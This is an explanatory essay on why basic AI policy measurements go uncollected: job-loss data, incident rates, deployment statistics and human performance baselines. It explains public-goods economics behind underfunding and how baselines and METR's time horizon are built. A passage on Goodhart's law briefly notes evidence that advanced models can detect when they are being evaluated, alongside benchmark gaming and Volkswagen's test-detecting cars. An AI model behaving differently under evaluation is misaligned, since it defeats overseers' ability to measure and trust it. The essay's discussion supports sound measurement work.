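# Why Basic Measurements for AI Policy Go Uncollected, and Who Should Fund Them

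## What AI policy needs to know and what is missing

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI), or prepare for its effects, need a few basic measurements: how well people do the tasks that companies now give to AI systems, how often those systems cause harm for a given amount of use, and who uses them for what. Statistical agencies, companies and academics collect some of these figures. Others are poor or missing, largely because they are expensive to collect and whoever pays for them gets only a small share of the benefit.

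US policymakers cannot say how many jobs AI has eliminated. Newspapers quote a number from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a private firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and tallies announced job cuts. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that, by the firm's count, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025.

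The tally records the reasons employers give. An employer may name AI to impress investors when the real cause was weak sales, or leave AI out to avoid bad publicity, so part of the rise since 2025 could be a change in what companies are willing to admit. The tally also omits jobs companies never filled, which may be the larger effect. Liya Palagashvili, a labour policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, told a Senate hearing in July 2026 that data on young workers in the fields most open to AI looked "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). A Census Bureau survey suggests much less disruption than the tally does. More than 95 percent of firms reported that AI had not affected their employment, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases, according to Goldschlag's *Measuring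 the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

Beech (2026) reviewed federal statistics source by source in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* and concluded that they cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is driving changes in the labour market. The official unemployment rate counts people who have no job and have looked for one, and it changes for many reasons at once. Claims for unemployment insurance miss everyone who does not file, which in some years has been most of the unemployed. Quarterly wage records follow individual workers from one employer to the next, but they arrive four to six months late and record the worker's industry but not their occupation. A researcher can see that someone left an insurance company, but not whether that person was a claims clerk or a programmer. Large employers must give advance notice of mass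 layoffs, but the notices go to state and local governments, which do not pass them to the federal government.

In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden proposed extending unemployment benefits to 52 weeks, twice the current length, whenever unemployment rises sharply (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026). An ordinary recession would trigger the extension as readily as AI would. A trigger tied specifically to AI displacement would require a measure of that displacement, which nobody has.

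### Baselines, exposure, rates and deployment statistics

A baseline is a measured starting point or comparison value for judging a change or an AI result. Much of the disagreement over jobs is about the baseline. Palagashvili also told the senators that some of the slowdown in hiring may have begun before the major generative AI models came out. If so, that part of the slowdown belongs in the baseline, and AI cannot have caused it.

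A human baseline is a measurement of how well people perform, under stated conditions, on the same task given to an AI system. Suppose a system reads 80 percent of a set of X-rays correctly. That result is alarming if radiologists read 95 percent correctly and impressive if they read 70 percent. The radiologists' score depends on how much time they had and whether they could look things up.

Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or sessions run. (Labour economists use the word differently. They call an occupation "exposed" when AI could do many of its tasks.) Dividing the number of harmful events by the exposure gives the incident rate. Fifty harmful events in a million chatbot sessions is a rate of 5 per 100,000, and the rate would be a thousand times lower if the same fifty occurred in a billion sessions. The difference between the count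 and the rate matters most when use is growing fast, because the two can then move in opposite directions. If incidents double while use triples, the rate falls by a third.

Deployment statistics measure who uses AI systems, how much and for what. A labour department, for instance, could use them to decide where to put retraining money. Agencies also need them to calculate incident rates, because even a perfect count of harms doesn't show how dangerous a system is per use unless they know how much it is used.

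| Measurement | What policy needs | Decisions that use it | Who collects anything now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human task performance | Scores, times and error rates of people doing the tasks that AI systems do | Whether a system may replace or assist a professional; what a test score implies about risk | Researchers and developers, usually for one test at a time | Comparable figures for skilled workers under realistic conditions, repeated as work changes |
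| Incident rates | Counts of harmful events, and the exposure behind them | Licensing, recalls, liability, insurance | Incident databases; companies, for their own products | Complete counts, and in most fields any measure of exposure |
| Deployment statistics | Who uses AI, how much and for which tasks | Unemployment insurance, retraining, choice of sectors to regulate | The Census Bureau, for firms; pollsters and academics; AI providers, from their own records | AI questions in the main worker survey; links from a firm's AI use to its workers' jobs and pay |

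Measuring human performance poorly can mislead as badly as not measuring it at all. At a Stanford workshop in 2019, the linguist Christopher Potts observed that comparisons with human performance often underestimate the humans, and that systems that do well on a narrow test often fail when somebody alters the examples slightly (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020, *Measurement in AI Policy*). A regulator who reads that a system has "passed human level" may therefore be looking at a human score that is too low and a machine score that is too high.

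### Four situations that look alike

Complaints about missing data tend to run together several different situations, and the differences affect what it would cost to put things right.

Some information is missing because nobody has asked for it. The Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of more than 65,000 US households behind the official unemployment rate, has no question about AI. Goldschlag explains that economists instead use a person's occupation to estimate how much of their work AI could do, then compare how people in different occupations fare. This method has given inconsistent results. One study Goldschlag lists found little difference in employment between workers more and less exposed to AI, while another found lower employment and shorter hours among the more exposed.

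Other measurements were made once and soon went out of date. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades tested commercial face-analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and others, and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) report in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that IBM responded by updating its system. The project's figures for IBM therefore soon described a product that the company had replaced. Official surveys also go out of date. The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey asked about AI in 2023, but the questions covered 2020 to 2022, and the bureau released the answers in autumn 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the answers mostly described firms as they had been before it.

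A third possibility is that the measurement exists but its owner does not share it. AI providers hold usage logs and billing data that would fill much of the deployment row in the table. Tom Mitchell and Erik Brynjolfsson gave an older example in a 2017 article, which Scientific American reprinted as *We Must Track How Technology Is Changing Work*. A job-placement website's data may show which retraining programmes get laid-off workers into new jobs. Sharing this would cost the website almost nothing and help the newly unemployed a good deal, but the website has little reason to publish it. Governments also fail to share data with each other, as with the layoff notices that stay with the states.

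Finally, even public figures can be impossible to compare. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question on business use of AI from use in producing goods and services to use in any business function. The share of firms answering yes rose from 10 to 17 percent, but part of that increase came from the new wording. In Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), Jack Clark, a co-creator of Stanford's AI Index, compared AI to a car industry that had never agreed on horsepower, so each maker advertised its engines in its own unit. Data from different US statistical agencies can also be hard to compare. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics keep separate registers of American businesses because Congress has not passed the law that would let them share the underlying tax data, and researchers have found substantial discrepancies between the two registers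 in economic activity by place and industry.

Adding a question to a survey helps when nobody has asked it before, but not when a company already has the answer in its logs. If the only problem is that two agencies define a measure differently, funding more collection could make matters worse by adding another incompatible series.

### The history of the complaint

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, warned about missing data on technology and work before today's AI systems existed. In *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce* (2017), it reported many anecdotes about large changes under way but "surprisingly little data" to tell which of them reflected national trends. The committee wanted federal agencies and other research sponsors to set up a sustained research programme, add questions to the main household and employer surveys,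 and create data centres that would combine company records with official statistics. It also wanted an AI progress index, built from results on standard tests in areas such as speech recognition and medical diagnosis, and a broader technology index modelled on the Consumer Price Index. It acknowledged that new government data collection would most likely need additional resources.

Mitchell and Brynjolfsson had co-chaired that committee, and in an article published as the report came out, they described policymakers as "flying blind", a phrase that stuck. They also said more about why, calling information the ultimate public good because people can share it at almost no extra cost, and asked for a trusted broker to hold private data and publish summaries.

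Some of this happened fairly quickly. In 2018 the Census Bureau launched its Annual Business Survey, which sampled 850,000 firms in its first year and included a rotating set of questions on advanced technology. Brynjolfsson led the outside team that helped design the first set. In 2023 the bureau added AI questions to a survey it runs every two weeks. The National Academies returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), in which a new committee reported "enormous progress" in the intervening years.

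That verdict is fair for firms' adoption of AI but generous for most other things. The committee itself noted that surveys collected little information about which tasks people use AI for, and that the official mapping of tasks to occupations changed slowly. It also noted that the Annual Business Survey was not timely, while private data were timely but available to researchers only case by case. The committee suggested a regular "task report", a counterpart to the monthly jobs report that would show which tasks were shifting between people and machines. Its chapter on measurement covers firms, workers and productivity, but not harm.

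The Stanford workshop took a wider view. The AI Index, a project that compiles public data on AI, brought together more than 150 people from universities, companies, governments and non-profit groups on 30 October 2019. Mishra and colleagues identified six problems from over 40 presentations: how to define AI, how to measure technical progress, how to use publication data, and how to measure economic effects, social effects and the risks of systems already in use. The definition came first because the other figures depend on it. Raymond Perrault, one of the organisers, asked afterwards whether an investment in self-driving cars counts as an investment in AI, since AI is a small share of the cost of building one. The discussion of deployed systems' risks produced mostly questions, including what metrics could track those risks at all. The organisers hoped to inspire research agendas, and the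 published account describes difficulties more than it sets out a plan with a budget.

Two years later, Clark, who had helped organise the workshop and had since moved to the AI company Anthropic, and Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge turned the complaint into a proposal for governments. They distinguished measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement to detect changes. They wanted governments to do both, and to keep the core of the work in-house even where outside researchers helped. Civil servants who ran the measurements would ask the questions that policymakers needed answered, and would build skills that other departments could use. They suggested pilot projects such as tracking concrete cases of harm from AI at national level, counting deployed systems in each sector, and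 following the use of AI for economically important tasks. These pilots resemble the measurements in the second and third rows of the table above.

Whittlestone and Clark recognized that a government might set up a measurement body that never connected with the people making decisions, but they dealt less well with access. In a footnote, they specified that governments would look at what is commercially available and would not seek more information from companies than an ordinary customer could get. A customer can test a face-recognition system for bias but can't find out how many times it ran last month, which is the measure of exposure needed to calculate an incident rate. As written, the proposal could have produced counts of harm and good audits, but in many fields it could not have produced incident rates.

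They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would deploy harmful systems that governments lacked the tools to address, surprised lawmakers would write hurried laws, and private interests would fund measurement that suited them. The last prediction is the easiest to recognise, since an outplacement firm now supplies the best-known count of AI job losses.

Governments acted mostly on one part of the proposal. The United Kingdom and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, and 11 jurisdictions now have such institutes or similar bodies, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 guest post on the OECD's AI site. These bodies test what AI models can do. The American institute does so under voluntary agreements with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Such tests cannot show how many people use a model or how often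 it injures a user.

Legislators have pressed for better data on AI's effects on jobs. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), Congress attached a directive to the 2026 federal budget telling the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's economic effects, "including job loss, creation, and displacement", and nine senators from both parties followed up with a letter that spring. The White House's AI Action Plan had already directed the Department of Labor to establish an AI Workforce Research Hub, which had not yet launched when GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* was written. A Senate bill from Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper would write the hub into law, add AI questions to federal surveys and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. A New York bill would go further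 by requiring private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce, and its supporters were pressing the governor to sign it in August 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). At the July hearing on the Senate bill, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center supported it and also asked for standard definitions, which the Stanford workshop had put at the top of its list almost seven years earlier.

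## Why no single actor pays

Expert panels have asked for better measurement of AI since at least 2017, but much of what they asked for still does not exist. This is partly because, as economists have long known, goods that people can use without paying tend to be underfunded.

Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* defined collective consumption goods as those that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. A few years later Richard Musgrave proposed a different test, based on whether the supplier can exclude people who haven't paid. Economists now usually call something a public good only if people can share it without using it up and nobody can be excluded from it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. National defence is the textbook example, and a published unemployment rate fits the definition equally well.

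A loaf of bread is worth baking if one customer will pay more than it costs. All the users of a public good share the same unit, so Samuelson added together what each of them would give up for it. His condition concerned quantity: a society should keep buying more of the good until the users' combined value for a little more equals the cost of that little more. For a good that somebody either supplies or doesn't, this comes down to

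v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ > c

where each v is the most that one user would pay and c is the cost.

Suppose a careful study of how accurately radiologists read X-rays would cost $5 million, and 50 hospitals, insurers, developers and agencies would each gain $400,000 from having it. The study would be worth $20 million in total, four times its cost, but none of the 50 would buy it alone, because the buyer would spend $5 million to gain $400,000. Sharing the cost is also hard. Thirteen users could cover it at about $385,000 each, but they would come out only about $15,000 ahead while the other 37 came out $400,000 ahead, so everyone would rather be one of the 37 and "free-ride", as economists call it. The same problem would arise if all 50 agreed to pay $100,000 each, because any one of them could drop out and still get the study as long as the others each paid about $2,000 more.

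An outsider who wanted to organise the purchase would need to know the $400,000 figure, but the users will understate the study's value if their bills depend on what they report. Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician* describes how Samuelson concluded that neither markets nor voluntary contributions could solve this problem and did not offer a method that could. Economists have since designed bidding schemes that reward honest answers, but these need large side payments to work. In practice, nobody knows what most AI measurements are worth to their users, so anyone who sets a budget for them is estimating.

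### Why information is hard to sell

A private firm might produce the study and sell copies, but *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why this tends to work badly. Copying information costs almost nothing, so once the study exists, society benefits most if everyone who can use it gets it for free. To earn anything from it, however, the firm has to charge, which excludes people who would have benefited.

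Suppose the same $20 million of value is divided unevenly, with ten users who would pay $1.2 million each and forty who would pay $200,000 each. A seller who has to pick one price would earn $12 million at the higher price and $10 million at the lower one, so it charges $1.2 million. The study gets made, but forty users go without it, and the $8 million it would have been worth to them is lost.

Arrow pointed out that any single buyer of information can destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information, and that the law can only partly prevent this. Buyers also can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Arrow thought they might rely on the average value of similar information in the past, which would lead them to buy the wrong things. These problems are worse for measurements than for most inventions, because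 a newspaper can publish an error rate in one sentence, while a competitor who copies a machine still has to build it.

A measurement's appropriability is the share of its total value that the party paying for it can capture. When 50 users benefit equally, it is 2 percent for each. Arrow expected underinvestment to be greatest in basic research, whose results are useful mainly as an input to other research. Human baselines and exposure figures are also useful mainly as inputs. For example, few people can use a count of last month's chatbot sessions until someone else has counted the injuries linked to them.

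Arrow concluded that government, or some other body that doesn't have to make a profit, would need to finance research. He was less sure how that body should set the amount, and thought it could probably do no better than judge future returns by past ones.

### When one large user pays anyway

Some groups get public goods without compulsion. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explained when this happens, and *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied the argument to NATO. When a group is very large and each member's share of the benefit is tiny, usually nobody pays for the good, which is why states levy taxes and trade unions demand compulsory membership. In a small group, one member may gain enough to pay for it alone. If one of the 50 users of the X-ray study stood to gain $6 million, it would pay the $5 million itself and the other 49 would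 get the study free.

Olson and Zeckhauser showed that the largest beneficiary of a public good pays more than its share. In a simple version of their model, a country called Big Atlantis buys as much defence as it would have bought on its own, and its ally Little Atlantis buys none. NATO spending in 1964 roughly fit this pattern. The United States spent 9 percent of its national product on defence, Belgium 3.7 percent and Luxembourg 1.7 percent. But Portugal, with one of the smallest economies in the alliance, spent 7.7 percent.

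The group also gets too little, because the big member won't pay for more once the extra cost exceeds its own extra benefit. Suppose a larger sample would add $3 million to the cost of the X-ray study, and would be worth $2 million more to the big user and $5 million more to everyone else. The big user won't pay for the larger sample, even though the total benefit of $7 million exceeds the cost.

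National governments and the largest AI developers are the obvious candidates for a big user that would pay for measurement alone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) suggests that powerful states could play a similar role for AI safety as a whole, by setting standards that mainly serve their own interests but also benefit others. But whoever pays for a measurement chooses what to measure. A developer that pays for a human baseline will choose tasks that matter to its product, and a government will survey its own firms.

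### Tests that wear out

The X-ray study is a single purchase. Tests of AI systems need constant replacement, and Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, built a model of what that does to the incentive to pay. A benchmark is a standard test on which developers compare their systems. In the model, a system's score on it is

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the system's real quality, ξ is systematic bias (if the system saw the questions during training, for example), ε is random error and B is the benchmark's validity. When validity halves, the random part of the score doubles.

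A test's validity comes from its individual questions. A question contributes most when its difficulty is close to the level of the best current systems, and less the more developers could train on it. If the leading systems all answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly and all fail another 10, only the remaining 30 distinguish between them. As the systems improve, the number of questions they all answer correctly grows. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding on which systems exceeded the human score within eighteen months of its release.

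Someone then has to write harder questions. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster as difficulty increases, because few experts can write questions that the best systems fail and that still have a defensible answer. Hiring thousands of ordinary question-writers doesn't solve this, because their questions are too easy.

The last part of the model is appropriability, the share of a benchmark's value that its producer captures. The best level of spending for society maximises the benchmark's full value minus its cost. A private producer captures only a share a of that value but pays the whole cost, so it maximises a times the value minus the cost, and always spends less.

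For a rough idea of how much sooner the producer stops, suppose that spending I produces value k√I. The best amount for society is I = k²/4, where the last dollar spent adds a dollar of value. A private producer that captures a share a of the value stops at I = a²k²/4, where the last dollar spent adds a dollar to its own share. Private spending is therefore a² of the optimum, or 4 percent when a is 0.2. If the optimum for a benchmark were $10 million, the producer would spend $400,000, and society would get a benchmark worth $4 million instead of $20 million.

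The 4 percent figure assumes that value grows with the square root of spending. If it grew with the fourth root, so that returns diminished faster, the same producer would spend about 12 percent of the optimum. No one knows the actual exponent, a. Esposito and Zhang list it as an open question, along with whether it varies between fields of testing. Their model gives good reason to expect too little spending, but no basis for saying how large the gap is.

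Esposito and Zhang's evidence on costs is also thinner than their theory. It comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI systems, and covers more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15 to 25 percent more per hour than in their main jobs. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. These figures fit the idea that good question-writers are scarce. But micro1 sells expert labour and benefits if people believe it is scarce, and the tasks include training work as well as evaluation. The data also cannot show how costs will change if AI systems become good at drafting and checking hard questions, which would weaken the assumption that costs rise ever more steeply.

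Companies can spend heavily on testing even when spending on shared tests is low. Esposito and Zhang describe firms that each pay for their own reviewers and monitoring because they don't trust public benchmarks, and then keep the results to themselves. Regulators and other firms may therefore learn nothing from this spending.

Becoming less useful as models improve is mostly a problem for tests. A survey question about whether someone used AI at work last week does not get easier, although the agency has to keep asking it. But any measurement that others can use for free gets too little funding, because whoever pays for it captures only part of the benefit.

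### What a measurement is worth

All of these arguments take the value of a measurement as given. Decision analysts calculate it by asking how much better people's decisions would turn out if they had the measurement. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, give the standard definitions in terms of expected losses. In terms of benefits, the value of knowing an uncertain fact exactly is

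E[max U(d, θ)] − max E[U(d, θ)]

where θ is the unknown fact, d is the option the decision-maker chooses, U is the net benefit and E means the average over everything θ might be. The left-hand term is the expected result of choosing after learning the fact. The right-hand term is the expected result of the best choice available now.

Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 million and has a 30 percent chance of preventing $400 million of harm and a 70 percent chance of preventing none. The rule is worth 0.3 × $400 million − $100 million, or $20 million, in expectation, so a regulator with no further information should adopt it. If a test could first show whether the rule works, the regulator would adopt the rule 30 percent of the time, for a net gain of $300 million, and otherwise do nothing. That raises the expected value to $90 million, so the regulator should be willing to pay up to the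 $70 million difference for the test.

The value of perfect information is an upper limit, because real tests are sometimes wrong. If this test gave the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not the rule worked, it would be worth $38 million. If it were right 55 percent of the time, it would be worth nothing, because even after a bad result the rule would look slightly better than doing nothing, and the regulator would still adopt it. A measurement has value only if some possible result would change what somebody does. The net benefit of a real study is the value of its imperfect results minus the cost of collecting them.

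Many official figures inform more than one decision, and the unemployment rate informs thousands. For such figures, Jackson and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker state how much it would pay to reduce the uncertainty by a given amount, and then compare possible surveys on that basis. They used this approach to work out which additional data would most improve British estimates of HIV prevalence, which combine several surveys and registers. Somebody could do the same for the share of workers who use AI, but the answer would still depend on someone deciding how much they would pay for a more precise figure.

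The safety rule also shows why a public body may underspend on measurement. The $70 million is the expected saving from not imposing a useless rule, and most of it would go to the companies that would have had to comply and to their customers. An agency that paid for a $5 million test out of its own budget would receive none of that saving. It can therefore capture as little of a measurement's value as a private firm does.

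### Causes other than free-riding

The actors discussed so far would all like the measurement to exist and hope that somebody else will pay for it. Sometimes, though, a company would rather it didn't exist. Free information can't harm a decision-maker acting alone, who can ignore it, but it can do harm when other people can act on it. A developer that counts injuries per million sessions may create evidence for a lawsuit or a recall. The count could be worth $70 million to the public and less than nothing to the developer, in which case a subsidy that covered only the cost of counting would not persuade the developer to do it.

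Companies can also influence the measurements that do get made. Esposito and Zhang extend their model to let a firm spend money on influencing a benchmark, and find that the incentive to do so grows as more depends on the score. They think the most common method is to influence which questions and kinds of failure the test covers. Volkswagen went further and programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and change how they ran until it was over, which the US Environmental Protection Agency learned in 2015.

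The law can block data sharing even when everyone involved would be glad to share. For example, it restricts the sharing of the tax data behind the two conflicting US business registers, and a bigger budget for either statistical agency would not change that.

In other cases nobody has agreed what to count. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in March 2026 that methods for monitoring AI systems after release, and even a common vocabulary for doing so, were still at an early stage, according to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). Agreeing on a definition differs from sharing a bill, because once most organisations count "incidents" in the same way, a newcomer gains by joining them and has little reason to defect. Reaching that agreement is hard because each organisation would prefer the definition it already uses, and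 somebody has to do the unpaid work of writing one that suits them all.

### Usage records are not pure public goods

Samuelson's early critics complained that few real goods fitted his definition. Stephen Enke pointed out that highways, hospitals and libraries all get worse when more people use them. Samuelson conceded the point, but replied that his public good was an extreme case and that most of what governments do lies somewhere between it and a purely private good. AI measurements also fall at different points in that range.

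| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| The holder can keep people out | Private good: an hour of a radiologist's time | Club good: an AI provider's usage records |
| Nobody can keep people out | Common resource: published test questions | Public good: a published incident rate |

Published test questions are more like a fishery than a pure public good, because anyone can use them but overuse depletes them. Esposito and Zhang call benchmarks public goods because one research group's use doesn't prevent another's, but in their own model a question loses value as developers train on it. A benchmark's owner can protect the questions by keeping them secret and publishing only the scores.

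Any number of researchers could study an AI provider's logs and billing data without using them up, but the provider can refuse access, so these records are not a pure public good. The provider has also already paid to produce them, because it has to log sessions to bill customers and fix faults. Arrow noted in 1962 that businesses learn about demand in the ordinary course of trade, while outsiders can learn the same things only with special effort.

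Free-riding explains only part of the difficulty with usage records. Someone would have to pay to clean the records, remove personal details and sort them into common categories. The larger obstacle is that the provider decides who sees them, and it may worry about competitors, its customers' privacy or what a regulator would find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that whether people can be excluded from a good depends partly on the law. A government could therefore change who has access to usage records by requiring companies to report. If a provider published a summary, that summary would become a public good.

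### Why companies publish anything

Companies publish a fair amount, although the simplest version of this theory implies they would publish nothing. AI providers release reports on how people use their products, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes its count of announced job cuts every month.

In experiments, people free-ride less than Mancur Olson's theory of collective action predicts. Typically, ten students receive €10 each and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone gives everything, each student ends up with €20. A student who gives nothing while the other nine give everything ends up with €28, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. Yet groups usually contribute 40 to 60 percent of the maximum, though contributions fall as the game is repeated. These results are evidence against the bleakest reading of Olson.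 They are weaker evidence about companies, which answer to shareholders and have more money at stake.

Companies probably publish measurements because doing so helps them sell something else. British lighthouse owners could not charge passing ships for the light, but they could often collect dues from ships that used the ports. The job-cut tally probably brings business to the outplacement firm that publishes it, since it puts the firm's name in front of employers about to lay people off. Test scores attract customers and investors. A provider that publishes usage data can show that its product is popular and useful, and may hope to influence how lawmakers see it.

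These motives also predict which figures companies will keep private. A company gains from publishing a number that makes it look good, in a format it has chosen, but much less from publishing one that lets outsiders compare its injury rate with a competitor's. Customers might come to treat a missing figure as a bad sign, which would push companies with good records to publish, but only if the published figures are comparable and customers notice when one is missing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers currently see their user data and internal safety test results, while regulators rely on public scores, audits, incident reports and news coverage.

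### Measurements that are not worth buying

Not every missing measurement should be collected. The 55 percent test of the safety rule, for example, would waste money at any price. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot* (2026) turns the same reasoning into a rule that organisations should not run a trial of an AI system if the information is worth less than the trial costs and nobody can name another reason to run it. Under this framework, a trial that records only a system's errors has no value as evidence of its benefits, though it may still be worth running to learn about risk. In public policy, the rule would count against an expensive survey of AI use in a small industry if the results would not change what any agency did. It would favour measurements that could inform a large decision where opinion is closely divided.

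A broader objection is that measures become less reliable once they are used to judge performance. Gasser and co-authors call this the measurement trap in their Issues in Science and Technology essay. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that people who know how they are being judged start working towards the measure and lose sight of its purpose. Schools teach to the test, and programmers whose managers count lines of code write long programs. Gasser and co-authors think AI is especially prone to this because developers can feed test results straight back into training without anyone having to understand the test first. They cite evidence that advanced models can detect when they are being evaluated, and OpenAI's disclosure that questions from several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. They think better tests help for a while but then become less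 reliable too. They conclude that measurement is unstable, but say explicitly that it is not useless.

The objection is strong for test scores, because developers can raise them through training and have a strong incentive to do so. Keeping the questions secret is only a partial defence. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six AI providers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks, and compared public benchmarks with ones the evaluator kept secret. Secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation is highly simplified, and Dave and colleagues treat its results as hypotheses to check.

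The objection has much less force against the other measurements that policy needs. No developer can train a model to change how accurately radiologists read X-rays, or how many households tell a government interviewer that they use AI. People can still distort such figures, for example if a developer picks a weak group of humans for its comparison or a company fails to report injuries. But auditors and independent samples can catch much of this, as they do with company accounts and tax returns.

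Even for test scores, decay is a reason to budget for replacements, as Esposito and Zhang's model also implies. Gasser and co-authors want oversight bodies to check regularly whether scores still match what happens once a system is in use. To do that, the bodies would need to know how often deployed systems cause harm and how much people use them.

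## Human performance baselines and controlled trials

Published human baselines, which show how well or how fast people do the tasks given to AI systems, are often of poor quality. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of general-purpose AI models against a checklist. It concluded that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI, which undermines many claims that a model is "super-human".

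Many AI tests are published without a human baseline. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers that introduced tests in which AI models answer questions about pictures. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and 28 of those did not say how many people took part. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues note that the original researchers may have been careful, but that readers can't tell whether they were.

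### How researchers make a baseline

Researchers start by deciding which people to compare the system with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, suggests a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, because the aim is to compare AI with people in general. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A hospital deciding whether to let a system read X-rays needs a sample of radiologists, because almost any medical system would beat a representative sample of adults.

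The people and the system should then work under the same conditions, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Kang and colleagues measured how much the conditions matter by collecting 35,136 answers from 153 people to questions about 960 pictures. They showed some pictures for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as the person liked, and asked the question either before or after the picture appeared. People were 67 percent accurate when they glimpsed the picture before seeing the question, and 81 percent accurate when they read the question first and had no time limit. Thirteen of 20 AI models beat people in the first condition, but only six beat people in the second.

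The 14-point gap is larger than the usual uncertainty because few test designers would choose an 80-millisecond glimpse. The gap between the two conditions without a time limit was 5 points. The answer format made a bigger difference. Human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points when Kang and colleagues replaced a choice of two answers with the tests' original choice of up to five.

How pictures are displayed can also affect human scores. V\* tests whether a model can find small details in large pictures, and its published human score is 99 percent. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 61 percent on a sample of its questions, even though they had unlimited time and only two answers to choose from. They saw each picture at a fixed size and could not zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see. A model that scored 80 percent would be 19 points below the published human score but 19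 points above the score of Kang and colleagues' participants.

Participants also have to make an effort. Kang and colleagues put eight attention checks into their online sessions and excluded anyone who failed more than two. Such checks suit questions that take a few seconds, but they don't show whether someone worked slowly through a ten-hour programming task. METR asks people to finish as quickly as they can. Paying only by the hour rewards slow work, and a flat fee rewards careless work, so a sensible payment scheme adds a bonus for finishing quickly and correctly.

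Researchers have to decide how to count people who fail a task. Suppose four engineers attempt one. Three finish, in 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the fourth gives up after 20. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, here the cube root of their product, which is 4 hours. The ordinary average of the three is 4.7 hours, and counting the fourth engineer as evidence that the task can take more than 20 hours would raise the estimate further. One of the method's main authors explained in a METR note that METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The same author estimated that using ordinary averages would have raised METR's human times by about 25 percent.

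Finally, researchers should report how uncertain the result is. Kang and colleagues typically collected six online answers per question in each condition. If five of six people answer correctly, the score is 83 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 36 percent to almost 100. Averages over hundreds of questions are much more precise. AI scores are also uncertain because a model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Burnell and colleagues add that even a precise score can mislead if the questions don't isolate the ability they are supposed to test.

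### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is probably the best-known measure built on human baselines. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. AI systems usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

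METR first estimates how long each task takes a person, then runs the model six times on each task. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour task.

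The original study used about 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. People made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours, or about three hours each. METR found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

As models improved, METR needed longer tasks, and most of its figures for how long people take on those are estimates. In January 2026 it expanded the set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. Where it lacks reliable measurements, METR uses experts' estimates or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

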